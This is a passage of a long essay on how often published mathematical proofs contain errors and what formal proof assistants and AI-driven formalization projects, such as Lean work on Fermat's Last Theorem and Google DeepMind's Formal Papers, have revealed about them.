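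A small example shows that this makes a difference. Let R be the real numbers, S the complex numbers, and M the complex numbers regarded as a plane over R. The plane has two independent directions, 1 and i, so the algebra built over R has two independent elements of degree 1, and it still has two after complex coefficients are allowed. But the algebra of M built directly over S, without enlarging M, has only one, because i is now a multiple of 1. Roby used the incorrect version to carry divided powers from one algebra to the other, so his proof that they exist failed.

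In *Sur la formalisation des puissances divisées*, the slides of a talk in Paris, Chambert-Loir (2025) says that the proof of Lemma 8 makes no sense, but that he and de Frutos-Fernández could repair it by generalizing the reasoning in Roby's Lemma 12. The repaired proof is simpler than the original. The theorem already had other support when the fault came to light. Roby had published another, simpler proof in 1968, apparently without pointing out the mistake, and Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched a sound argument in the appendix to a book on crystalline cohomology.

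The proof that Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández wrote in Lean keeps Roby's main idea, which is to start where calculation is easy.

1. Choose a ring S of polynomials with whole-number coefficients that maps onto R, and a module L over S that maps onto M and has a basis, so that each of its elements can be written in only one way.
2. Allow fractions in S. One can then divide by n!, and the divided powers exist.
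3. Check that the divided powers of elements of the algebra built from L stay inside that algebra, as T⁴/8 did above.
4. Map the result down to R and M, and check that elements which become zero on the way have divided powers that also become zero.

By the end of 2025 they had checked all of this except one of Roby's results about bases, which they temporarily assumed as an axiom. Geometers mostly use these constructions without examining the details, but anyone formalizing results that depend on them has to build them first, and the full details take up more than a hundred pages of research. Wheeler, writing to a mailing list about the proof language Metamath, quoted a summary of *New Scientist*'s December 2024 report that described the discovery as accidental and the repair as quick.

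### Formal proofs written by AI

Anthropic's AI agents finished formalizing all of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. In April, Buzzard could not see how anyone would do this by 2029. He expected AI to struggle with the theorem's definitions, many of which Mathlib lacked.

AI systems had begun with easier targets. In early 2026 the company Math, Inc. used its system Gauss to formalize Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack balls in eight dimensions, and then her proof with four colleagues for 24 dimensions. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan had already divided the eight-dimensional proof into small tasks for volunteers. For 24 dimensions, a company researcher told Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, Gauss received only the paper. Scientific American puts the resulting formalization at about 120,000 lines, whereas Hales puts it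 at about 500,000, later cut to 200,000. The magazine says the company's systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers, but it doesn't identify any in Viazovska's.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an eleven-day run, from 7 to 17 August 2026, in which teams of agents based on the company's model Claude wrote about 13 million lines and proved 29,511 theorems that the final result uses. People suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the statement of the theorem. The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. For the older theorems that the exposition cites, they proved only the special cases they needed.

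The false statements that Anthropic describes came from the agents, not from the human literature. On the last evening, for example, after another agent had objected, one agent admitted that it had wrongly approved a lemma. It had reasoned that if rF = rG for two maps F and G, then F = G. This fails for angles when r is 2, because an angle and the same angle plus 180 degrees have the same double. The inference is valid for maps that respect addition, but the lemma did not assume that they did. Earlier that day, an agent had approved a different false lemma after arguing for a case that it should have calculated, and another agent found the counterexample by calculating it.

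Anthropic's announcement reports no fault in Wiles's proof or in the 1995 exposition. This is limited evidence that those texts are correct, because the agents could prove each statement in any way that worked. They could have avoided a faulty step without anyone recording it.

Axiom, another AI company, did report faults in its human sources. In October 2026 it announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. All finite groups are built from these groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes, and the classification lists several infinite families of them and 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 715 papers and books.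 Engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of AI agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

Most of the problems Axiom found were misprints, errors in tables, and missing hypotheses, but it counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. That is about one for every 440 pages of the original proof, although the figure depends on what Axiom considered noteworthy. The most serious deviation concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which group theorists use to show that the list is complete.

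*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains what it means for a finite group G to be unbalanced. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements, where a subgroup N is normal if gN = Ng for every g in G. For an element t that is its own inverse, let C be the group of all elements x in G that commute with t, meaning that xt = tx. G is unbalanced if, for some such t, O(C) is not contained in O(G).

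The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form such a group. Let t swap the first two cards. The 12 rearrangements that commute with t are those that keep the first two cards in the first two places. Those that only rotate the last three cards form a normal subgroup of these 12, so O(C) has three elements. The only normal subgroup of odd size in the whole group is the one that leaves every card where it is, so O(C) is not contained in O(G).

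The theorem classifies groups with this property. Cook reports that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the published 1986 proof depends on. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it by a different route, so the classification also stands. However, Buzzard writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the formal statement's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

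Group theorists had fixed a larger gap in the classification without a proof assistant. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the manuscript meant to cover one class, the quasithin groups, was unfinished, and its author never published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new proof of more than 1,200 pages.

### Sound understanding or well-chosen theorems

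In each of these cases the main theorem was true, even where the published proof was faulty. Many mathematicians explain this by saying that experts understand their subject better than they write it down. They know examples, related results and other ways to reach the same conclusion, so a wrong line in a paper doesn't mislead them for long. Roby's lemma fits this explanation well, since he had stated the theorem correctly two years earlier and his successors had other proofs. When the mistake became known, Buzzard argued that mathematicians had used crystalline cohomology so heavily since the 1970s that any real problem with it would have been found.

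But people choose which theorems to formalize, and they mostly choose ones they already trust. In his slides, under the heading "Formalization as publicity stunt", Buzzard says the field has always picked targets that look impressive but are within reach of its tools, such as the four-colour theorem, the odd order theorem and the Kepler conjecture. For twenty years the field's best-known benchmark was Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 famous theorems, and Xena's *FLT* notes that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last one on it to be formalized. When the proof of a famous theorem holds up under formalization after decades of study, that tells us little about an ordinary paper that three people have read.

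Lists of completed formalizations are also biased in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. No team can complete a formal proof of a false theorem unless the checker or the axioms are faulty, so such a list would contain only true theorems even if half of all attempts had failed. Formalizers have found published results that are false, but those don't appear on these lists.

Theorems whose proofs were in doubt can help separate the two explanations. Scholze worried that his proof might fail, and the referees could not certify Hales's proof. Both theorems turned out to be correct, though both proofs needed repairs. This is evidence for the experts' judgment, but there are only two cases, and in both the author thought the theorem was very probably true.

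Another way is to look at supporting results, which nobody picked for their fame. A team that formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem needs Roby's theorem whether or not anyone has read his proof, and Axiom had to work through hundreds of papers, some much better known than others. Axiom resolved all 34 deviations, and the classification still held. This is better evidence than the survival of the headline theorems, but it is still not a fair sample of mathematics, because other people had built on these results for decades and a false one would have had many chances to contradict another result.

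The speed of repair is also evidence of whether experts understand more than they write. If they do, they should be able to fix a flaw soon after learning of it, without giving up their main idea.

| Fault | Who found it | Time to repair | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's two exchanges, 1879 | A reader, 1890 | 86 years | The same plan with many more cases |
| Wiles's first proof, 1993 | A reviewer, 1993 | About a year | An approach he had discarded |
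| Quasithin groups, 1983 | Group theorists | About 20 years | A new proof of over 1,200 pages |
| Roby's Lemma 8, 1965 | Formalizers, 2024 | Short | Sound proofs already existed |
| Scholze's infimum | Formalizers, 2021 | Short | Minor changes |
| Unbalanced group theorem, 1986 | Formalizers, 2026 | Within a 24-day project | A different route |

The faults that formalizers found were quick to repair, while those that took years to repair had been found through ordinary reading. This doesn't mean that formalization finds only shallow mistakes, because formalizers mostly started after specialists had studied the proofs for decades and found many of the deep ones. The remaining mistakes were often misquotations, missing cases or slightly wrong numbers, and anyone who knew the subject could see what the author should have written.

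Kempe's proof is the clearest case against relying on expert confidence. For eleven years, mathematicians believed a true theorem because of an argument that did not establish it. When Heawood showed them the mistake, none of them had a better argument, so their understanding of why the theorem was true had been no sounder than Kempe's proof. A correct proof took most of a century and required a computer.

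## Published results that turned out false or unprovable as stated

Besides famous theorems, formalizers have checked narrower results that fewer people had read closely. One of these needed a new proof, another was repaired using a stronger theorem, and a third was false. Mathematicians also found, without using a computer, that a well-known theorem about the shapes of spaces did not hold. One of its authors became a leading advocate of proof assistants.

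### A reversed inequality in the Morse lemma

The Morse lemma concerns δ-hyperbolic spaces, in which each side of a triangle made of shortest paths stays close to the other two, within a distance that depends only on the number δ. A quasi-geodesic is a path whose positions f(x) and f(y) at times x and y are at most λ|x − y| + C and at least |x − y|/λ − C apart, for fixed numbers λ and C. By the lemma, a quasi-geodesic in a δ-hyperbolic space stays within a fixed distance of the shortest path between its ends, however long it is. This is false in the ordinary plane, where the path along the two equal sides of a right triangle is a quasi-geodesic but gets arbitrarily far from the third side as the triangle grows.

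In *A quantitative version of the Morse lemma and ideal boundary fixing quasiisometries*, Shchur (2011) looked for the best possible bound on the distance. An older proof had given a bound that grew like λ⁸. Shchur's was a constant times λ²(C + δ), and he gave an example to show that λ² cannot be improved.

His proof starts from the point z of the path that is farthest from the shortest path. He cuts off both ends of the path, joins the new ends by a new shortest path, and repeats this until z is close to the newest shortest path. Each cut reduces z's distance to the shortest path by at most 7δ, so bounding the number of cuts, n, bounds the original distance. To bound n, he uses the fact that a path far from a shortest path has a very short projection onto it, so the pieces he cuts off must be very long. Let Xᵢ be the length left after i cuts, suitably rescaled. Then n is at most a fixed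 multiple of λ² times the sum of the terms e^(−Xᵢ)(Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ).

Shchur then claimed that this sum is at most the area under the curve e^(−t) from 0 to infinity, which is 1. Each term is the area of a rectangle with width Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ and height e^(−Xᵢ). The lengths shrink with each cut, so Xᵢ is the left end of the interval, where the curve is highest, and the rectangle extends above the curve. A single cut from 10 to 0 would contribute 10, already more than 1. The inequality therefore goes the wrong way, and without the claimed bound the number of cuts could grow with the length of the path.

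Sébastien Gouëzel noticed the mistake while building a library on hyperbolic spaces in Isabelle. In *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, Gouëzel and Shchur (2018) keep the overall strategy but choose the cuts more carefully. The rectangles would fit under the curve if their heights came from the length before each cut. To arrange this, they draw the perpendicular from z to the shortest path and search zones around it, each about twice as wide as the last. They look for a piece of the path that stays at least some distance d′ from the perpendicular but whose outer end is within 4d′ of it. The search must end because the path starts at a finite distance from the perpendicular. The piece is exponentially long in d′, while the length before the cut is at most 6λd′, so the comparison with the curve now holds in the needed direction.

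The new bound is 92λ²(C + δ). Shchur's constants were 312 for C and about 37,724 for δ, so his theorem was true as printed, although his proof did not establish it. Isabelle helped the authors lower the constant because they could change one estimate and immediately see which later steps failed. A simpler version of the argument, which they print in full, gives a constant of 2,460.

They also had to state a condition that textbooks usually omit when replacing a path that jumps with a continuous one of limited speed. The ends of the path must be at least 2C apart. Otherwise the path might jump a distance C almost instantly, and no continuous path of limited speed could follow it. The *Journal of Functional Analysis*, which had published the original article, printed Gouëzel and Shchur's corrigendum in 2019.

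### A voting theorem that failed for larger elections

Random dictatorship is a voting rule that picks one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite candidate. It works only if every voter has a single favourite. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, asked whether the rule can be extended to voters who rank some candidates equally. They required the extended rule to treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. It also had to be efficient, meaning that no other lottery over the candidates would suit everyone at least as well and someone better. Finally, it had to be strategyproof, meaning that no voter could get a better lottery by lying. They concluded that no such rule exists for four or more voters and four or more candidates.

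Their proof derives a contradiction for exactly four voters and four candidates, using 13 sets of preferences. One paragraph then extends the result to larger elections. Suppose a suitable rule existed for five voters. Four voters could use it by adding a dummy fifth voter who is indifferent among all the candidates. That would give a suitable rule for four voters, which is impossible.

In *Verifying Randomised Social Choice*, Eberl reports that he quickly formalized the case of four voters, but that the extension to more voters broke down. That step turns a five-voter rule into a four-voter rule by adding a dummy voter who has no single favourite. A rule that extends random dictatorship has to agree with it only when every voter has a single favourite, so the five-voter rule need not agree with random dictatorship in any election that includes the dummy voter. The resulting four-voter rule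 may therefore not extend random dictatorship, and the contradiction no longer follows.

The authors published a corrigendum adding the assumption that the rule ignores voters who are indifferent between all candidates. A stronger theorem made this assumption unnecessary by showing that no rule for at least four voters and four candidates has the other four properties, whether or not it extends random dictatorship. Adding dummies is valid for this theorem because it preserves all four properties.

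Brandl, Brandt and Christian Geist already had a computer proof of the stronger theorem when Eberl began. Their program had found that 47 of the 31,640,625 possible sets of preferences for four voters and four candidates were enough for a contradiction. But nobody had verified the program, and no person could follow the proof. Eberl derived the contradiction again in Isabelle and gradually turned it into a readable argument, which appears in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016). The argument uses 85 separate conditions just to express that voters cannot gain by lying. The original theorem was therefore true, but the only known proof without the extra assumption was much harder than the published one.

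### A false stability condition in particle physics

The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second Higgs field to the Standard Model of particle physics. Its potential assigns an energy to each possible value of the two fields and is stable if that energy never falls below some fixed number. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a test for stability that became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith (2026) proved that the test is wrong in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*.

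Apart from the case where both fields are zero, one can describe their values by a size K₀ > 0 and a vector k of length at most 1. The potential is then

V = K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k),

where J₂ and J₄ depend on the model's parameters. The 2006 paper treats V as stable exactly when every k satisfies one of two conditions: either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0. For any single k, this correctly determines whether V has a lowest value as K₀ varies. When J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, that value is −J₂²/(4J₄). But it depends on k, and the test doesn't stop it from falling without limit as k changes.

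In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be 0 because k has length at most 1. So J₂ is also 0 there, and the potential passes the test. But the potential has no lower limit. For k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) with small θ, the lowest value of V is about −1/θ², which is −100 when θ is 0.1 and −10,000 when θ is 0.01.

Tooby-Smith checked the counterexample in Lean and proved a correct test. V is bounded below exactly when there is a single number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k, J₄ ≥ 0, and J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ whenever J₂ < 0. V then never falls below −c. This test is harder to use because one has to find c, and whether a simpler test exists is an open question.

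He expects the error to do little damage to later work. It affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists consider only the J₄ part, where the 2006 conclusions hold. He had chosen the paper because he thought it would be easy to formalize and unlikely to contain an error. He believes this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization.

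### Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem

Topologists describe a space partly by its points, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those, and so on. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic structure that records all of this. In a space, many rules of algebra hold only up to deformation. For example, waiting before following a path gives a slightly different path, which can be deformed into the original. In a strict ∞-groupoid, such rules hold exactly. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof that strict ∞-groupoids can still describe every space up to deformation, provided that following a path and then retracing it need only be deformable to standing still, not equal to it.

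Carlos Simpson refuted this in 1998. In *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, he proved that no strict structure of this kind correctly describes the surface of a ball, even if one ignores everything above dimension three. The difficulty comes from the rules for doing nothing. Let a and b be deformations that begin and end with standing still at one point. One can combine them side by side (a ∘ b) or one after the other (a · b), and four of them arranged in a square give the same result whether one combines the rows or the columns first. Write 1 for doing nothing. If combining anything with 1 leaves it exactly unchanged, then

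a ∘ b = (a · 1) ∘ (1 · b) = (a ∘ 1) · (1 ∘ b) = a · b = (1 ∘ a) · (b ∘ 1) = (1 · b) ∘ (a · 1) = b ∘ a.

So in a strict structure, a and b change places by an exact equation, which keeps no record of how they moved. On a sphere, they change places by moving around each other, and two such exchanges make a full turn that no further deformation can undo. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* likewise attributes the problem to the exact rules for identity arrows, the operations that do nothing.

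Simpson could not find the mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's 1991 proof and concluded that either his paper or theirs contained an error. Mathematicians already knew that strict structures fail if going back along a path must cancel it exactly, but Kapranov and Voevodsky's definition was looser. According to *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), most people by then accepted Simpson's result but still did not know where the 1991 proof went wrong. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) attributes the failure to underestimating the complexity of diagrams of combined deformations. In 2020, 29 years after the proof was published and 22 years after Simpson's refutation, *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* located the crucial mistake in the proof of Lemma 3.4 and gave a counterexample. The mistake is in a sentence beginning "Therefore",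 which asserts that a sequence of elementary moves, such as moving brackets, connects two ways of composing a diagram. A group of mathematical institutes still credits Kapranov and Voevodsky with proving the result on its web page about *homotopy type theory*.

Voevodsky (2014), in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, wrote that he had believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013. By then he had spent several years on univalent foundations, a new basis for mathematics designed for proof assistants, so accepting Simpson's refutation cannot be what first led him to that work. Urban (2014), in *formal proofs*, a mailing-list message, traces Voevodsky's motivation to a general worry about errors in advanced research, which began after he had seen several faulty proofs and contradictory theorems in his field go unresolved for some time. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent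 Foundations* reports his estimate that a mathematician's work is 5 percent creative insight and 95 percent checking one's own results, and his view that more original ideas need more checking. He wanted computers to do some of that checking.

### Why readers missed the mistakes

Voevodsky also thought others had missed such errors because a hard technical argument by a trusted author, if it "looks similar to arguments known to be correct, is hardly ever checked in detail" (quoted in Bernstein's *Proof errors*).

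All four faulty steps use methods that work in similar cases, so a reader who recognizes the method has little reason to test it. Mathematicians often compare a sum with an integral, and the direction of the inequality depends only on whether the terms rise or fall. Adding indifferent voters is a standard way to extend voting theorems, and it works for the other four properties. Checking one k at a time is enough for any potential with J₄ > 0 everywhere. Moving brackets connects all the ways of composing a simple chain of paths.

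Few people had reason to read these steps closely. The Morse lemma has many proofs, but only Shchur's gave the bound with λ². Physicists cited the 2006 paper often, but many of them needed only the part about J₄. There is less evidence that the authors' reputations mattered. Voevodsky thought they did, and Tooby-Smith trusted the paper he chose partly because it was a standard reference, but nobody has compared how closely readers check work by well-known and unknown authors.

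In a mailing-list discussion with Paulson and colleagues about published corrections, Eberl wrote that most of the mistakes he finds while formalizing are easy to fix and go unreported. When he politely emailed authors about more serious ones, they replied only about half the time.

### Whether a central theorem has fallen

In October 2014 Hendrik Boom suggested on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list that machine checking might come of age when it revealed a critical flaw in an important proof and put the theorem itself in doubt. Rob Arthan replied that this was like saying the car would come of age when it could fly. Chow (2014), in *formal proofs /query*, was fairly sure this had never happened, but thought the question was badly posed because it combined so many conditions. People would have to prove a major theorem without a machine, study the proof closely, and declare it correct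 with extremely high confidence. Someone formalizing it would then have to find a major error that nobody could repair for a long time. Chow also gave an example of the reverse, in which Edward Nelson claimed to have formally verified a proof that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent, and human readers found the mistake.

No case since 2014 meets all of Chow's conditions. The stability theorem comes closest, because it was a standard reference for twenty years and turned out to be false. But there is no sign that many people had studied its proof closely, and Tooby-Smith published a correct test along with the counterexample. The classification of finite simple groups still stands, even though Axiom found what Bernstein lists as counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about it.

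AI systems disproved famous conjectures in 2026. Buzzard's Xena post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how ChatGPT disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* discusses an AI counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Because nobody had proved these conjectures, these results show that experts can expect the wrong answer, but not that experts had accepted a faulty proof.

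Chow's conditions exclude the accepted theorems overturned by ordinary means. Bernstein lists a 1961 theorem by Jan-Erik Roos that, according to Amnon Neeman, many people knew and used before Neeman described a counterexample in 2002. In 2007 Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem that the *Annals of Mathematics* had published in 1999, and wrote that he did not know whether it was true. These were specialist results, less central than Fermat's Last Theorem. The record is therefore good evidence for theorems that many people have studied and reached by several routes, but much weaker evidence for a result that depends on one technical argument, even if many people use it. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OCB2, a method of encrypting and authenticating data that later became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and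 showed how to attack the method in practice.

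## How often accepted papers contain errors

Few people have tried to measure how often accepted mathematics papers contain errors, and their estimates range from about 4 percent to a third. Much of the difference comes from what they counted as an error. Estimating a rate requires checking a whole set of papers, because a list of broken proofs leaves out the papers that someone checked and found correct.

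### Bergman's reviews

George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, reviewed published articles for *Mathematical Reviews*. Unlike most reviewers, he read the articles carefully, and he found errors in many of them. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 of Bergman's reviews and judged that 17 of the papers, a third, contained an error. *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) defines an error as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct, which excludes misprints. Lamport counted only errors he considered serious, not mistakes that are easy to correct (*Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, 2022).

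Eight of the 17 papers had an incorrect result. In the other nine, Bergman's reviews showed errors only in the proof. Lamport had sometimes said in talks that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, and in 2019 he apologized and corrected this to "incorrect proofs or theorems". By then he had found all 84 of Bergman's reviews online. Of these, 28 (again exactly a third) reported errors, and 11 (13 percent) reported incorrect results.

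Lamport admits that his classification is subjective, since it depends on guessing what an author believed. He is somewhat reassured that he classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and got the same total. But the second time he couldn't decide about one review, and he counted it as error-free to match the earlier number. He also noticed that two of the 51 papers only corrected errors that Bergman had already reported. Leaving them out gives 17 of 49, or 35 percent.

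Bergman's 84 papers are all in his own area, mostly the theory of rings, so they aren't a random sample of mathematics. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should be much different, but he has no data from them. Even a random sample of 84 papers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Bergman may also have missed errors, in which case the rate in these papers is higher than a third. The only other data Lamport could find came from a 2013 article by Joseph Grcar on how many papers have published corrections, but Grcar says that few errors are reported that way.

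### What a flag in Formal Papers means

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a far larger collection, *Formal Papers*, for which AI translated thousands of research papers in mathematics and computer science into Lean. Reports disagree about the total. *谷歌用AI形式化验证2.4万篇数学论文，1109篇关键结论被证伪* (DoNews, 2026), an automatically generated news item, gives about 24,000 papers. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, by miho, a contributor to the Czech site Root.cz, gives 25,031. The best-documented figure is 27,939, which Vibe Math Lab counted on 5 December, according to *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (Radar Digital, 2026). The repositories went online in stages from 2 December, so the totals may differ because people counted on different days.

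About 90 percent of the papers date from 2021 to 2026. Many were published in journals or conference proceedings, but the collection also includes preprints that no referee has read.

新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) gives the fullest account of how a theorem gets flagged. Google's model Gemini 4 writes a paper's definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean. If it cannot prove its Lean version of a theorem, it may look for a counterexample. If it finds one and Lean accepts the proof, the paper's entry lists the theorem under "Refuted Key Results". 1,109 papers have such an entry.

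One of them is about Bayesian learning, in which a program updates probabilities as data comes in. Parts of its argument assume that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits the data, reaches its minimum. The AI gave a function that, like e^(−x), approaches 0 as x grows but never reaches it. Scholze had overlooked the same possibility in his proof about liquid vector spaces. Several theorems in the Bayesian paper depended on the assumption, so the AI added it as a condition and proved the corrected versions. The project's notes treat the gap as repairable.

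Other flags look more serious. Root.cz reports that in a 2025 journal article on averages in dynamical systems, the AI repaired one false claim but found further problems it couldn't repair.

However, the formal statement that Lean refutes may not be what the paper claims. The AI can misread a definition, overlook a condition stated elsewhere in the paper, miss a convention that every specialist knows, or work from an outdated version. It also takes as axioms some well-known results, which the project calls megatheorems, because no formal proof is available yet. If the AI misstates one, Lean may accept a refutation of a true theorem, just as the contradictory axioms about equal figures would have let Beeson's team prove anything.

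Google DeepMind therefore warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements are faithful, how the AI worded the megatheorems, and the AI's remarks about each paper. People have mostly not done this checking so far. The entries are labeled "agent-reviewed", meaning AI agents reviewed them, and "not-contacted", meaning nobody had yet written to the papers' authors.

### From flags to an error rate

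Dividing 1,109 by 28,000 gives 4.0 percent, and dividing it by 24,000 gives 4.6 percent, so the dispute about the total hardly matters. Two other unknowns matter much more. Let p be the share of flags that are real, and let s be the share of papers with a false key result that the system manages to flag. Real flags then make up 4% × p of the collection. If r is the true share of papers with a false key result, real flags also make up r × s of the collection. Therefore

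r = 4% × p / s.

| | System flags all false results | Half of them | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flags are real | 4% | 8% | 16% | 40% |
| Half are real | 2% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| A quarter are real | 1% | 2% | 4% | 10% |

The same 1,109 flags are thus compatible with a rate of 1 percent and with a rate of 40 percent.

Smaller projects provide a little evidence about p. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five himself. In some cases, a stated theorem had a counterexample. Another mistake was in a 2023 paper of his own, where the proof of Theorem 17 describes certain maps incorrectly, although the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had told him about the same problem a few months earlier.

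If "a few dozen" means between 24 and 60, 8 to 21 percent of the papers had a confirmed mistake. This is more than the 4 percent in Formal Papers, but Castillo-Ramirez also counted faulty proofs of true theorems. He included at least one paper that he already had doubts about, and he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. Five flags are also too few to estimate p well. If only 60 percent of such flags were real, all five would still be real about one time in 13.

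The flags were much less reliable in a check of astrophysics papers. A widely shared post in November 2026 announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors. Durrett's *In defense of astrophysics* (2026) replies that many of these were the AI's own errors, which experts could spot quickly. Durrett asked an astrophysicist, Paul Torrey, to look at some of the claims about papers he knew. In the first item on the list, the AI objected to a statement that simulations match observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. Durrett doesn't give the overall share of flags that were false. He also points out that the project screened about 50,000 papers, mostly for things like plagiarism and text written by chatbots, and examined only 659 in detail. The 872 errors amount to fewer than two per hundred papers screened, or more than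 one per paper examined in detail.

The flags in Formal Papers are probably more reliable than those, because each comes with a counterexample that Lean has checked, whereas deciding whether a simulation agrees well enough with observations takes judgment. The main remaining worry is mistranslation, and nobody has measured how common it is. Measuring it would not be hard. Castillo-Ramirez says he can verify in a few minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Checking all 1,109 flags at ten minutes each would take less than five working weeks, although no single person knows enough mathematics to judge them all. Checking a random hundred would give p to within about ten percentage points.

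The errors that the system misses are harder to find. It can write its own proof of a true theorem without detecting that the published proof is wrong. It might add a missing condition while translating, which would make a false theorem true. It could also miss a counterexample. If the project leaves out papers that the AI couldn't formalize, the 4 percent doesn't cover them. One way to estimate s would be to run the system on papers with known errors, such as the 28 in Bergman's reviews.

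All this explains how 4 percent is compatible with Bergman's third. In 17 of his 28 cases, the reviews reported a faulty proof but no incorrect result, and Formal Papers isn't designed to flag those. The fairer comparison is with the 11 papers, or 13 percent, that had incorrect results. The two figures would agree if every flag were real and the system caught 30 percent of the false results, or if half the flags were real and it caught 15 percent. Neither seems far-fetched. But Lamport also left out easily corrected mistakes, so he might not have counted the loss function. Bergman's papers and those in Formal Papers also come from different fields and decades, so there is no reason to expect their rates to match exactly.

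With a looser definition, almost every paper has errors. In Formal Papers, 75 percent of entries carry remarks about differences in wording and other minor objections. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that a checker built on GPT-5 in late 2025 flagged at least one objective error in 99.2 percent of the papers it examined from leading AI conferences and journals. More than half of the errors involved mathematics or formulas. But only 30.8 percent of the papers from the NeurIPS conference and 23.8 percent of those from the ICLR conference had a substantive error that might affect how a reader interprets the results. An error rate is hard to interpret without a definition of error and some idea of how many flags are false.

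### Whether use and re-proof filter out errors

Even a high error rate in published papers might do little harm if mathematicians don't rely on a theorem just because it is in print. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that publishing a proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem. A mathematician first explains a new proof to colleagues and, if they find it believable, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal, where referees read it. After publication, readers who believe the theorem restate it in their own terms, generalize it, find other proofs, use it in larger proofs and connect it to other fields. If none of this leads to a contradiction, they come to regard the theorem as established. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and said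 that most are ignored.

In one of their examples, two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that describes part of a space's shape. They exchanged proofs, and neither team could find a mistake in the other's, though both had strong reasons to look for one. A third team then obtained another proof, which agreed with the American result, and the Japanese team went back to its own proof. Mathematicians thus learned which result to doubt from an independent proof, after reading line by line had failed.

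De Millo and colleagues were mainly attacking program verification, which tries to prove by formal logic that software meets its specification. They argued that such proofs are long and dull, and that nobody would explain one to a friend or reuse its ideas. They concluded that people could believe such a proof only blindly or not at all.

Lamport's data show that using a theorem can spread an error instead of exposing it. Two of the eight incorrect theorems in the first 51 reviews were false because they relied on results from other papers in which Bergman had found errors. People also relied on Roos's false theorem for decades. Use exposes an error only when it leads to a visible contradiction or makes somebody reread the original proof.

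The classification of finite simple groups gives a rough idea of how many errors are left in published proofs after decades. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification, all minor and correctable according to the company. If those papers are among the 715 papers and books that Axiom's team counted, about 7 percent of the sources contained an error that Axiom noticed. The main theorem was still true, which fits what De Millo and colleagues say about theorems, but errors can remain in the printed proofs long after specialists have accepted the result.

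### The replies

The journal printed replies to their paper in November 1979, under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Many readers were delighted, including one who was glad to learn why he needn't look for formal proofs of his company's programs. But Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that he didn't believe its correctness "is to be decided by a general election". He compared testing a program on a few examples to how geometers before Euclid tested a theorem on a few diagrams.

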